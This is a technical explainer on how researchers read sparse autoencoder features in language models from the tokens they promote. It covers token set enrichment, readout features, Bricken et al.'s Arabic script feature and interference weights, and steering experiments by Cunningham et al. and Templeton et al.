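Partition features are the best reason to look beyond a feature's top ten tokens. Bloom and Lin couldn't tell from the dashboard what feature 4467 does, but separate histograms for tokens with and without a leading space showed that it promotes tokens without one. Ten such tokens in a list look like unrelated words. A Neuronpedia user filed another partition feature under '" token" vs "Token"', but its automatic labels are about names of places and people and about notable events.

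The boundaries between the classes are vague. Bloom and Lin gave no exact thresholds, did not count the features in each class, and suspected that suppression features may just be partition features specific to certain contexts. The measures can show that a feature promotes a small group of tokens, but someone still has to work out what concept the tokens share.

### Token set enrichment analysis

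To identify the group, Bloom and Lin adapted a method from biology. Gene set enrichment analysis starts from a ranking of genes, for example by how much more active they are in cancer cells than in healthy ones, and tests whether the genes in a known set are concentrated near the top. Token set enrichment analysis does the same with tokens:

1. Prepare a library of token sets, each of which is a hypothesis about what a feature might promote. One of Bloom and Lin's sets contained the 1,691 tokens made up entirely of digits, and another the 2,775 made up entirely of capital letters.
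2. Rank the whole vocabulary by a feature's logit weights.
3. Go down the ranking with a running sum, which rises at every token in the set and falls at every other token. The enrichment score measures how far the sum moves from zero.
4. Repeat this for every feature and every set, look for unusually high scores, and check them by plotting the logit weights of tokens inside and outside the set.

Suppose three of ten tokens belong to the set. In a simple version, the sum rises by 1/3 at each of the three and falls by 1/7 at each of the others, so it ends at zero. The sum peaks at 0.86 if the three are in first, second and fourth place, but at only 0.24 if they are in second, fifth and ninth.

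The method uses the whole ranking, and because the token sets are chosen in advance, nobody can invent a theme after seeing the list. But it can only find sets that someone thought to include. Bloom and Lin used spelling patterns, grammatical categories from an automatic tagger, and the 300 most common American names for boys and for girls. They tested the 5,000 features with the highest skewness.

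Bloom and Lin also did not estimate how many high scores would arise by chance, as biologists normally do. Testing 5,000 features against just the five spelling sets takes 25,000 tests, so a conventional 5% threshold would produce about 1,250 false positives if no feature were related to the sets. Some sets also had generally higher scores than others. Bloom and Lin therefore set no threshold and looked closely at only the most extreme features.

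### Three features in detail

Feature 5382 had the highest score of all, for the set of verbs ending in "-ing". The top ten tokens on its Neuronpedia dashboard fit that set: " owning", " producing", " importing", " generating", " treating", " putting", " bringing", " exercising", " organising" and " creating". Bloom and Lin saw no narrower theme among them. A few tokens in the set, including " Viking", "Ring" and "String", had low logit weights. The tagger had misclassified these as verbs, so the feature separated verbs from other "-ing" words better than the test set did.

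The two activation-based labels for this feature concern technology and programming. They may be poor labels, or the feature may be active mostly in technical writing, at points where an "-ing" verb is likely to follow. We can't tell which from the token list, because it doesn't show when the feature is active.

Feature 89 promotes both short and long tokens in capitals, but the top of its list is misleading because the tokens there are all short. Neuronpedia lists " WA", " HI", " MI", " FL", " DE", " SC", " SEA", " FR", " ON" and " NET". Six of the ten are postal abbreviations for American states, so a reader could easily conclude that the feature is about states. Bloom and Lin read it as promoting two-letter tokens in capitals. But the enrichment test picked it out for capitals in general, and the histogram showed that it promotes many longer tokens in capitals too. The feature also seemed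 to improve the model's predictions before text in capitals that wasn't limited to two-letter tokens. Short tokens may come first because GPT-2 splits many words in capitals into pieces, so the next token is often short.

Feature 2896 scored highly for boys' names and not for girls' names, which suggested a feature for male names. Its top ten tokens on Neuronpedia include " Rodrigo", " Theodore" and "Roger", but also " Mr", " businessman", " preacher" and " rapper". Nine of its ten most suppressed tokens relate to women, such as " girls", " sisters", " womb" and " moms". The feature seems to be about gender more broadly, and names came up in the test only because they were in its library. The feature's skewness wasn't negative, so the class statistics also wouldn't have shown that it suppresses words about women.

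Bloom and Lin concluded from the texts that activate this feature that it often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". One of the automatic labels refers to punctuation and the other to people and current events, but neither refers to gender. A reasonable description is that the text is about a man and a new phrase is starting, so male words are more likely. Reaching this description requires both the texts and the tokens.

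Feature 18206, which the test linked to girls' names, also promoted names outside the top 300, such as " Nicole" and " Louise". It was active on female names, most strongly on the second piece of a name that GPT-2 splits in two, such as "ole" in "Carole". Because GPT-2 has tied embeddings, the promoted names could reflect the name the model has just read or one it is about to write. Bloom and Lin did not settle what the feature does.

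### Why tokens are poor units for concepts

Tokenisers split text into pieces that are efficient to process, but these pieces often don't match units of meaning. The first token on the list for feature 2896 is "HAEL", presumably from "MICHAEL", and the sixth is "uterte", from the former Philippine president Duterte. A reader who knows the full names can guess where these tokens come from. Many characters outside the Latin alphabet are harder to recognise, because a tokeniser may split one character into several bytes that mean nothing separately. Most of the suppressed tokens for the "guidance on how to" feature are pieces of this kind.

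Spelling variants take up space in the list. On Neuronpedia, the ten top tokens of a feature labeled "documentation links and related topics" contain only four different words: "introduction" in three forms, "concepts" in four forms plus its Chinese equivalent "概念", "Installation", and "Using". The feature's most suppressed tokens include " documentation" and words for "official" in several languages. The promoted words look like section headings, so the feature may be active when the text has already mentioned official documentation and a heading comes next. If so, the label describes the context well, even though the feature makes the word "documentation" less likely.

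Translations create a similar problem. A model may represent a concept the same way in every language, but it can only express that concept through tokens in particular languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) took features that activate mainly on one language and projected them onto the vocabulary. Early-layer features promoted generic tokens or a mixture of languages, while later-layer features increasingly promoted coherent vocabulary from one language. The study concludes that later layers capture more language-specific concepts. That may be right, but the projection tends to be less accurate far from the output, so early features could look mixed even if they were just as language-specific.

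Some tokens, often frequent words, appear on too many lists because their vectors are unusually long. Shu and colleagues describe a correction based on mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The correction favors tokens that are specific to the feature in question and gives less weight to those that score highly for many features.

No single token expresses concepts such as "guidance on how to", "this bracket is still open" or "the speaker is being sarcastic". A token list can at best contain words that tend to follow in such contexts, and the reader has to infer the concept from them.

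One token can have several meanings. The token " bug" has the same vector in $W_U$ whether it refers to an insect or a software fault, so if it is near the top of a list, its logit weight doesn't show which meaning the feature promotes. The reader has to look for clues in the nearby tokens in the list.

### Splitting the tokens themselves

Another approach is to divide each token's vector into smaller parts that different tokens can share. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, did this by training an SAE on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on a model's activations. Each row $w_v$ becomes an average row $\mu$, plus a weighted sum of a few directions $g_j$, plus an error $r_v$:

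$$w_v = \mu + \sum_j c_{v,j}\, g_j + r_v$$

They call these directions readout features. A logit is a dot product with a row of $W_U$, so the difference between two logits also splits into parts. For a vector $h$ that is ready for the unembedding, and tokens A and B,

$$h \cdot (w_A - w_B) = \sum_j (c_{A,j} - c_{B,j})\,(h \cdot g_j) + h \cdot (r_A - r_B)$$

The average row cancels out. Each term of the sum except the last is the contribution of one readout feature, and the last term is the SAE's reconstruction error.

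For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gives "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The readout features contribute 20.43 to this difference, with an error of −0.06, and the largest contributions come from features associated with software defects. For a comparison without the SAE, He et al. listed the tokens closest to the direction from "error" to "bug". The top 30 were all spelling variants, fragments or translations of those two words, so the list did not show which kind of bug was meant.

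The reconstruction is good but far from perfect. He and colleagues tested it on 8,009 logit differences from six models, and counted a case as covered if the features alone favoured the right token and came within 50% of the true difference. Coverage was 72% to 81%, depending on the model, 9 to 17 percentage points higher than with the best simpler method. When they replaced the whole unembedding matrix with its reconstruction, the top token stayed the same in 74% to 90% of cases for seven of eight models. For the eighth, Gemma-4-E2B, it stayed the same in only 33%, although the reconstruction captured most of the variance in the matrix's rows.

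They then tested whether readout features can distinguish between meanings of the same word, using 20 ambiguous words in sentences where the word's meaning was known. For each meaning, they chose eight features from training sentences, and assigned each new sentence to the meaning whose features contributed most. Accuracy was 90% on Qwen3.5-2B and 92% on Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 41% when they shuffled the training labels. A simple classifier using the model's whole final vector reached 96% and 97%, so eight features per meaning retain most of the relevant information.

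Readout features can also match across languages. He et al. compared fitted lenses, which transform an intermediate vector with a map learned from sample texts before applying $W_U$. They applied two lenses to the same vector in Qwen3.5-9B, taken from a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK. The lens fitted on English text predicted "London", and the one fitted on Chinese text predicted "伦敦". The same readout feature contributed most to both predictions. In Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese lenses predicted different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language. When the English and Chinese predictions differed, the same readout feature contributed most to both about 60% of the time in Ministral and 44% in Qwen.

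Bloom and Lin suggested trying a fitted lens on SAE features. These results imply that the language of the token lists would depend partly on the texts used to fit the lens. The plain projection has no fitted map, so it avoids this problem.

He and colleagues applied their method to vectors from a running model, not to the decoder directions of SAE features. The same algebra should work for those directions, but whether it would name features better is untested. The explanations are also fairly long, typically needing 65 to 107 readout features, depending on the model, to account for 80% of the contributions to a single score. Retraining the SAE with a different random seed changes individual features considerably, although a new run recovered 72% to 75% of the related tokens that two earlier runs agreed on.

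Readout features are also named from token lists. A language model drafted each label from the tokens whose rows scored highest for the feature, and one of the researchers checked 99 of the labels. In 66 cases the tokens were relevant to the example and the feature contributed in the expected direction. Another 14 labels described only the form of a token, such as a single capital letter after a space.

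## What did the one-layer study by Bricken et al. establish?

These ways of naming a feature all assume that its token list reflects something the model does with the feature. The main argument for that assumption comes from Bricken et al., who studied a language model so small that a feature can influence almost nothing except the next token.

The model has a single layer, an attention block followed by an MLP with 512 neurons, and its residual stream has 128 dimensions. The researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, hoping that very long training would give cleaner representations. They then ran it over 40 million passages and trained SAEs on 8 billion of the resulting MLP activation vectors.

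Most of the analysis concerns one SAE, called A/1, which has 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. The researchers set aside 168 features that never activated in a sample of 100 million tokens and 292 that activated less than once in a million tokens, which leaves 3,636. A/1/3450 is feature 3450 of this SAE, and the A refers to the transformer. They also trained a second transformer, B, with the same design and data but a different random seed.

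### Why logit weights count as separate evidence

SAE training uses only activations. If Arabic and English passages differ on the way into the MLP, they will probably differ inside it too, whether or not the model uses the difference. The logit weights also depend on the MLP's output matrix $W_{down}$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which play no part in the training. Bricken and colleagues therefore use the logit weights for validation, much as one tests a hypothesis on data that was not used to form it. If the tokens a feature promotes match the text on which it activates, the SAE's training objective can't explain the match, so the explanation must lie in the model.

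The premise that training gave the SAE no information about downstream effects is almost exactly right, although some could have entered when the researchers chose their settings. They compared SAEs partly by how well the transformer predicted text when the SAE's output replaced the MLP activations, and partly by whether the features looked interpretable. This could favour SAEs whose features affect the output, but it could hardly cause an Arabic feature to promote Arabic tokens in particular.

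For the match to be evidence, it must also have been able to fail, and the model's dimensions suggest that it could have. $W_{down}$ maps the 512-dimensional activation space to 128 dimensions, so at least 384 dimensions of that space have no effect on the output. The SAE has to reconstruct those dimensions as faithfully as the rest, and a feature that lay mostly within them would have had very small logit weights.

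The match proves a little less than it may seem to, because training has already adjusted the MLP so that its activity on Arabic text helps predict what comes next, which is usually more Arabic. Any direction that resembles this activity should therefore promote Arabic tokens, including one computed without an SAE by subtracting the average activation on other text from the average on Arabic text.

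Sensible logit weights are good evidence that a direction matters to the output, but weak evidence that the SAE has divided the MLP's activity into the right parts. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

### The Arabic script feature

A/1/3450 is the feature they examine most thoroughly. To check when it activates, they needed a way to recognise Arabic script that didn't depend on the model. They scored each piece of text $s$ by

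$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)}$$

which is positive when the text is more likely in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. Arabic letters occupy their own blocks in Unicode, the standard list of characters, so this is easy to estimate.

By this measure, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, a share about 600 times as large. Among those active tokens, the share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. The measure counts punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, so 81% is probably an underestimate.

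A/1/3450 doesn't activate on the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different feature activates. The tokeniser also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and A/1/3450 typically activates on the second, while another feature activates on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the activation of A/1/3450 has a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score, so the label "Arabic script" is accurate but slightly too broad.

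Projecting the feature onto the vocabulary gives each token a logit weight. In a histogram of these weights, most tokens cluster around zero and a much smaller group lies far to the right. The smaller group consists of Arabic characters and tokens that help form them, notably the bytes D8 and D9, with which many Arabic characters begin. Someone reading a list of the top tokens might not recognise those bytes as Arabic, but in the histogram they fall in the same group as the complete characters.

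These weights could still overstate the feature's role because of their size, competing features or the approximate normalisation. To rule this out, the researchers ran the model on real text as far as the MLP, subtracted the feature's contribution at every token, and let the model finish. This ablation measures the change in the actual probabilities, with the real normalisation and competing features in place.

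In the examples Bricken et al. show, removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Only predictions of punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts improved, which makes sense if the feature shifts probability towards specifically Arabic characters. The effects were larger where the feature was more active. The evidence is a set of marked-up passages, with no summary figure for how much the feature lowers the loss.

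Bricken et al. also tried the reverse of ablation, fixing the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which would normally be followed by more numbers. The generated text matched the Arabic interpretation. This shows that the feature can cause such text, but it would never be this active after a list of numbers in normal use, so the ablation is better evidence of its usual effect.

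Inspecting individual neurons would not have revealed the Arabic script feature. Bricken et al. searched the 20 examples that most activated each neuron and found only one containing Arabic script. The neuron whose activity is most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and its top tokens include Russian and Korean. Its logit weights for Arabic tokens are only slightly positive on average, and some are negative.

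### What the logit weights add to a label

The researchers repeated the analysis for features that respond to Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. They chose these features because simple rules can recognise the text, and they call the selection cherry-picked. The results were similar. For example, the DNA feature's top tokens are all combinations of nucleotide letters, such as "AGT" and "GCC".

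A/1 has one feature that fires more on letters in base64 text and another that fires more on digits. They promote largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature has much lower logit weights for digits. Bricken and colleagues trace this to the tokeniser, which merges adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token can't be followed by another digit. A reader who saw only a label such as "base64 digits" wouldn't know that the feature makes a digit less likely to come next.

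In other cases, the promoted tokens distinguish features that activate on the same word. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature activates on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". Larger SAEs have several narrower versions of this feature. The one for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

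The tokens that one feature promotes can activate another feature at the next step. In variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature activates on the words in capitals and another on the underscores, and the model alternates between them as it writes. The researchers compare such groups to finite state automata, which are machines that move between a fixed set of states. They point out that the features interact only because each generated token becomes part of the next input, and that the model did not learn them as a group.

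### Is the typical feature like this?

To get beyond chosen examples, one of the paper's authors, working blind, scored 162 features and neurons for interpretability. He gave separate scores to different ranges of activation strength, 412 in all, because many neurons look consistent if one reads only the strongest examples. The rubric awards up to 14 points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
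| Fit with the tokens on which the feature is active | 0–5 |
| Fit with the tokens it promotes | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether their effects are clearly separate in size from those that do | 0–1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 means he couldn't form a hypothesis. The other criteria add up to at most 11, so a score of 12 requires at least one point for the promoted tokens. At least half of the feature intervals therefore belonged to features whose tokens made some sense to him. But the rubric required him to form his interpretation from the texts and the promoted tokens together, so we can't use his scores to test one against the other.

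Bricken et al. used Anthropic's model Claude 2 to test whether explanations of features could predict the tokens those features promote. Claude 2 first wrote an explanation of each feature from 49 examples of text. In a separate session, it received the explanation and 100 tokens, half of them random and half from the feature's most promoted tokens, and judged whether each could plausibly come next after the feature activated. Average accuracy was 74% for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

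An accuracy of 74% is well above chance, but it leaves many promoted tokens unexplained. Claude must have recognised 48% of the promoted tokens if it never mistook a random token for a promoted one, or 58% if it did so for a tenth of the random tokens.

The test has a larger problem, which is clear only from the paper's appendix. When Claude wrote the explanations, it could see the tokens at the top and bottom of each feature's list as well as the texts. The researchers left the top ten tokens out of the test and used roughly the next fifty, but if the top ten are Arabic characters, many of the next fifty probably are too. The test therefore measures partly whether the explanation predicts the output and partly whether the list is consistent. Neurons had the same advantage and still did much worse, so the gap between them and features remains meaningful. However, it may be wider than it would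 have been if Claude had not seen the tokens, because the top of a coherent list makes the rest easier to predict.

Interpretable features also do not account for everything the MLP does. When the output of A/1 replaced the MLP activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides. An SAE with 131,072 features kept 94.5%. Bricken et al. regard such percentages as overestimates because the baseline, the model with its MLP removed, is especially bad. They found that a new transformer trained with a small MLP could reach similarly high percentages.

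The main results seem to be reproducible. In a comment published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports that he trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. However, more than half of the features belonged to a cluster of features that were very rarely active.

### A model with shuffled weights

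If features reflect patterns in the text, an SAE might find interpretable ones even in a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their trained transformer, which kept the same values but made their arrangement meaningless. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations and ran the same tests on its features.

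| Test | Features of the trained model | Neurons of the trained model | Features of the shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rubric | Median 12 | Median 0 | Lower than for the trained model's features |
| Predicting activations from an explanation | Better than neurons | Worse than features | Highest median |
| Predicting promoted tokens from an explanation | Median 74% | Median 53% | Median 50% |

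The middle row is surprising because, on the test that uses only activations, features of a model with meaningless weights had a higher median score than those of the trained model. Many of that model's features activate on every instance of one token, such as "span" or "nature", which is easy to explain and predict. Among features that respond to more than one token, those of the trained model did better. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, later found a similar problem in many settings across the Pythia family of models.

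This is a strong reason to look at the output side as well. In the shuffled model, a feature that activates on "span" has no sensible relation to the tokens it promotes, and the last row of the table reflects that. But the 50% in that row was inevitable, because shuffling the output matrices removes any connection between the text on which a neuron fires and the tokens it promotes. The control shows that Claude can't pass the test by, say, accepting every common word, but not how a model would score if it had learned something and its SAE had found the wrong features.

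### The same feature in two models

The result hardest to reconcile with interpreting features from token lists comes from comparing transformers A and B. For each feature in A/1, the researchers looked for the feature in the corresponding SAE for B whose activations on the same text were most similar. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the same search among neurons. The Arabic feature and its counterpart, B/1/1334, had a correlation of 0.91.

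Two features can activate on the same text and serve the same function but have surprisingly different logit weights. The logit weights of the two Arabic features have a correlation of only 0.23, and such mismatches were widespread. In the most extreme case, the activations of A/1/3949 and B/1/3321 have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both features activate on abbreviations for PLOS journals in citations such as "@pone.0082392" and predict the full stop that follows "pone".

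The low correlations are less damaging than they look, because a correlation over the whole vocabulary gives every token equal weight. Suppose that a share $q$ of the tokens lies $k$ standard deviations above the rest in both models, and that all the other variation is independent noise. The correlation is then

$$r = \frac{q(1-q)k^2}{1 + q(1-q)k^2}$$

If 1.2% of the tokens are Arabic and lie five standard deviations above the rest, $r$ is 0.23, even though both features promote exactly the same tokens. The 1.2% and the five standard deviations are invented, but the scatter plot for the real pair has a similar shape, with the Arabic tokens together in the top right corner and the other tokens in a cloud around zero.

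For the PLOS features, the full stop is the only token with a high weight in both models. One shared token in a vocabulary of 50,000 barely affects the correlation, even if its weight is ten standard deviations from the mean, so noise can easily make the correlation negative. A standard list of ten tokens would show the full stop and nine meaningless tokens.

### Where the noise comes from

Bricken and colleagues attribute the cloud to interference from superposition. Ideally, the Arabic feature would have a logit weight of zero for " table". But its contribution passes through a residual stream with 128 dimensions, far too few for every feature to be perpendicular to every unrelated token.

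Even a feature that promoted no particular tokens would have a top ten, and some of the weights in it would look substantial by chance. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.09 in magnitude. But by a rough calculation, the closest of 50,000 random token vectors to a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.36.

Training does little to remove these weights if they don't make the model's predictions worse. A feature that is active only after "pone" can raise the logit of " table" considerably without doing harm, because other parts of the model make " table" so unlikely there that it still won't appear.

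To measure agreement where it matters, the researchers used only the tokens that actually come next. At each position $j$ in a sample of text, they multiplied the feature's activation by its logit weight for the following token:

$$\text{attribution}_i(j) = f_i(j)\;\ell_i(t_{j+1})$$

For the PLOS features, the next token is nearly always the full stop, so the nine meaningless tokens hardly affect this measure. Features that activated on the same text in the two models generally agreed on it. Part of this agreement is built in, because the activation is one of the factors being multiplied. But shared activation doesn't guarantee agreement, because the products would be uncorrelated if the logit weights for the actual next tokens were unrelated noise centred on zero.

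In 2023, interference was still a hypothesis that fitted the plots. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the plots in a network where they knew which weights were real. The network had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and recover them, so every weight between two different features was unwanted. When they trained two copies of the network, the real weights were large in both, but the unwanted weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other, much as with the Arabic pair. They describe the work as very preliminary, and it shows only that interference can produce this pattern.

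Bricken et al. also needed a more complicated toy model to reproduce the base64 feature, whose real and accidental logit weights overlap in size. A token such as "fr" occurs in base64 but is also an abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the model to promote it only moderately. No cut-off on weight size can separate such tokens from the noise. The Arabic feature is an easy case because its tokens form a clearly separate group.

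Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in a trained language model by measuring how individual weights affect the loss. They used another one-layer transformer, with 256 dimensions and a transcoder in place of an SAE. For one feature that activates on Chinese text, the top of the token list contains the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, as one would hope. The weights to these tokens improve the model's predictions.

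One feature activates mainly on the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights are for Arabic tokens. Those weights either do nothing or make predictions worse. Someone who read only the token list would probably call this an Arabic feature. The training data included only documents labelled as English or code, so Arabic tokens were probably rare, which may be why training never corrected the weights.

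Errors in the transcoder can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happens on the direct path from input tokens to logits, which involves no learned features. Turner and colleagues found that for the token "IN", the largest weight on this path promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

They propose ranking a feature's tokens by how much each weight changes the model's predictions. For a logit weight $\ell$, a feature activation $f$ and a token probability $p$, their measure is

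$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell^2 \; \mathbb{E}\big[f^2\, p(1-p)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of text. The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny for tokens that are never plausible when the feature is active. With equal logit weights and activations, a token at 10% counts 90,000 times as much as one at one in a million. Ranking by this measure moved the Arabic tokens down the French feature's list, although some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones. It also requires running the model on a lot of text, which the vocabulary projection avoids.

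### Why one layer is the most favourable case

In this one-layer model, a feature can be useful only by changing the prediction at the position where it is active, so its logit weights show every use it could have. In a model with more layers, later layers can also use a feature, so it may be useful even if its logit weights give no sensible list of tokens.

The causal checks are also easier to pass in a one-layer model. When the researchers set a feature to zero, the logits change by the feature's activation times its logit weights, apart from the normalisation. Ablation and pinned sampling could have shown that the effects were too small to matter or were outweighed by other features, but they could hardly have shown that the Arabic feature promotes something other than Arabic. In a deep model, where the total effect can differ from the direct effect, the same experiments would be a much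 harder test of the token list.

Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the nearly linear path from features to logits makes this model's features more likely to be linear, and that the results may be less likely to generalise for the same reason. They also note that stronger activations must have larger effects in a one-layer model, but that only heuristic arguments support this for larger models. They are somewhat reassured that other researchers had already found interpretable features in models with several layers.

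This model is a hard case only in that its residual stream is narrow. The typical similarity between random directions falls from 0.09 in 128 dimensions to 0.016 in 4,096, so accidental matches with the vocabulary should be weaker in a wider model, unless the model uses the extra dimensions to represent more features.

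## What do Cunningham et al. and Templeton et al. add?

Papers on SAE features often cite Bricken et al. together with two other works, both on models with more than one layer. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on small open models, and Templeton and colleagues trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet. In such models a feature's direct effect can differ from its total effect, so either group could have tested whether token lists still describe features there, but together they report the top tokens of only one feature.

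### Interpretability scores in the Pythia models

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with the residual streams of Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 512 dimensions, and Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. Their SAE uses one matrix for the encoder and its transpose for the decoder, so each feature has a single direction, used for both detection and reconstruction. They chose this design partly to avoid deciding which of two directions should count as the feature's meaning.

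Cunningham et al. measured how interpretable the features are with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which a feature is strongly active and writes an explanation of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation didn't help predict them.

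Cunningham et al. compared 150 SAE features with 150 directions from each of four other sets: the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, the directions of greatest variance (principal component analysis, or PCA), and the directions along which activations look least like a bell curve (independent component analysis, or ICA). SAE features scored far higher on interpretability in the early layers. The coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions.

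Features can score higher than the alternatives even if the typical explanation isn't good. The first five features in layer 1 scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, an average of about 0.31. The feature with the negative score had the explanation "actions performed by a subject or object", which would fit a large share of English text.

The advantage also shrank with depth. In layer 4 the SAE features scored about as well as the ICA directions, and in the last layer they were barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in late layers, or that late features may be more complex. They also suggest that late features are often best explained by their effect on the output, and GPT-4 had no information about that effect.

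If the last explanation is right, it is a good argument for token lists, because the projection is most accurate in the last layer. An easy test would have been to give GPT-4 the top tokens of each last-layer feature and see whether the scores rose. The paper doesn't report such a test, so the low scores could equally mean that the late features are bad.

### Changing the answer to a sentence

A feature can have a clear explanation without affecting the model's predictions. Cunningham and colleagues used a task called indirect object identification to test whether their features do affect them. The model has to complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the right answer is "Bob".

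They also ran Pythia-410M on a version of the sentence with a different name, such as "Vanessa", in place of "Bob". They then went back to the original sentence and gave some of its features the activations they had in the changed one. If $F$ is the set of chosen features, $f_j$ a feature's activation on the original sentence and $\bar{f}_j$ its activation on the changed one, the new residual stream at each position is

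$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar{f}_j - f_j)\, d_j$$

A search algorithm chose the features one at a time, each time looking for the one that brought the model's predictions closest to those for the changed sentence. At layer 11, about halfway through the model, getting equally close took fewer SAE features than PCA directions and a smaller total change to the residual stream. An SAE trained without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. However, the sparser SAEs could not ultimately get as close, because their reconstructions leave out some information.

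This is good evidence that the model uses the information in these features. The evidence is about groups of features, and it is about their total effect, since about half of the model's layers come after the change. The experiment doesn't depend on what individual features are called, so it can't show that a name is right.

### The apostrophe and the closing bracket

Cunningham and colleagues looked at both the text that activates individual features and the features' effects on the output. Their main example, feature 556, activates mostly on apostrophes, especially when the activation is strong. Its weaker activations include other punctuation.

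They measured its effect by ablation, removing only as much of the feature's direction as it took to switch the feature off. With a single direction $m$ of length one for both encoder and decoder, and a bias $b$, an active feature has activation $f = m \cdot x + b$. Subtracting $f m$ from the residual stream gives

$$m \cdot (x - f m) + b = f - f = 0$$

so the subtraction removes exactly what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. The rest of the model then runs as usual, which means that the result includes the response of the later layers.

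The logit for the token "s", as in "let's" or a possessive, fell the most. About 12,000 other logits also fell, and the researchers left out those that fell by less than 0.1. As with logit weights, one has to look at the largest effects and ignore many small ones.

The result makes sense, but "s" would be a poor name for the feature. Someone who saw only that token might guess that the feature represents plurals, or the letter itself. "Apostrophe" is incomplete too, because two other features also activate on apostrophes, one in words like "I'll" and the other in words like "don't". A good description, such as "an apostrophe that an s is likely to follow", has to draw on both the activating text and the output.

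Cunningham and colleagues projected only one feature onto the vocabulary, number 2027 in the last layer of Pythia-70M. It activates on text inside brackets, and its top tokens are all variants of the closing bracket. Cunningham et al. say that the last layer's role is to output directions that correspond directly to tokens in the unembedding matrix. This explains why the projection works there, but gives no reason to expect it to work equally well several layers earlier.

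They also tried to find connections between layers from the weights alone. They took features from layer 4, passed their directions through the next MLP, and checked whether the results resembled features in layer 5. They found no meaningful connections, and suspected that a feature's direction alone is too unlike the MLP's normal inputs. The vocabulary projection avoids this problem by skipping the later layers, so it can't show what those layers do with the feature.

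The main limitation the paper reports is that its SAEs lose information. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 40 equally likely tokens. The method also worked less well on MLPs, where many features never activated.

### Labels from text, tested by steering

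Templeton and colleagues interpreted features from the texts that activate them. For four features with straightforward interpretations (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure), they used the model Claude 3 Opus to rate about 1,000 activations of each feature, from 0 (the interpretation is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations were highly consistent with the interpretations. Weak activations were less consistent. For example, the transit feature was weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use.

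These ratings show that the concept is usually present when the feature is active. Templeton et al. found it hard to measure the converse, whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. As a basic check, they ran the model on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in each one.

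The four features were chosen for clarity, so the researchers also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons. On average, the features scored higher on interpretability. They were also distinct from neurons, since 82% of features in the smallest SAE had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

To test the effect on output, they used steering, and fixed (or "clamped") a feature's activation at a value $c$ at every token. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error as it was, so clamping changes the residual stream by

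$$(c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

When Templeton et al. set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set the transit feature to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

This is a strong test of the labels. The researchers had based them on texts where the features were active, then clamped the features in conversations where they were inactive, so the labels could easily have failed to predict what happened. In seven cases, they also tried a simpler method, subtracting the average activations on a few examples without the concept from those on a few examples with it. The resulting directions steered the model about as well as the SAE features in two cases and had no useful effect in the other five, though more examples might have improved them.

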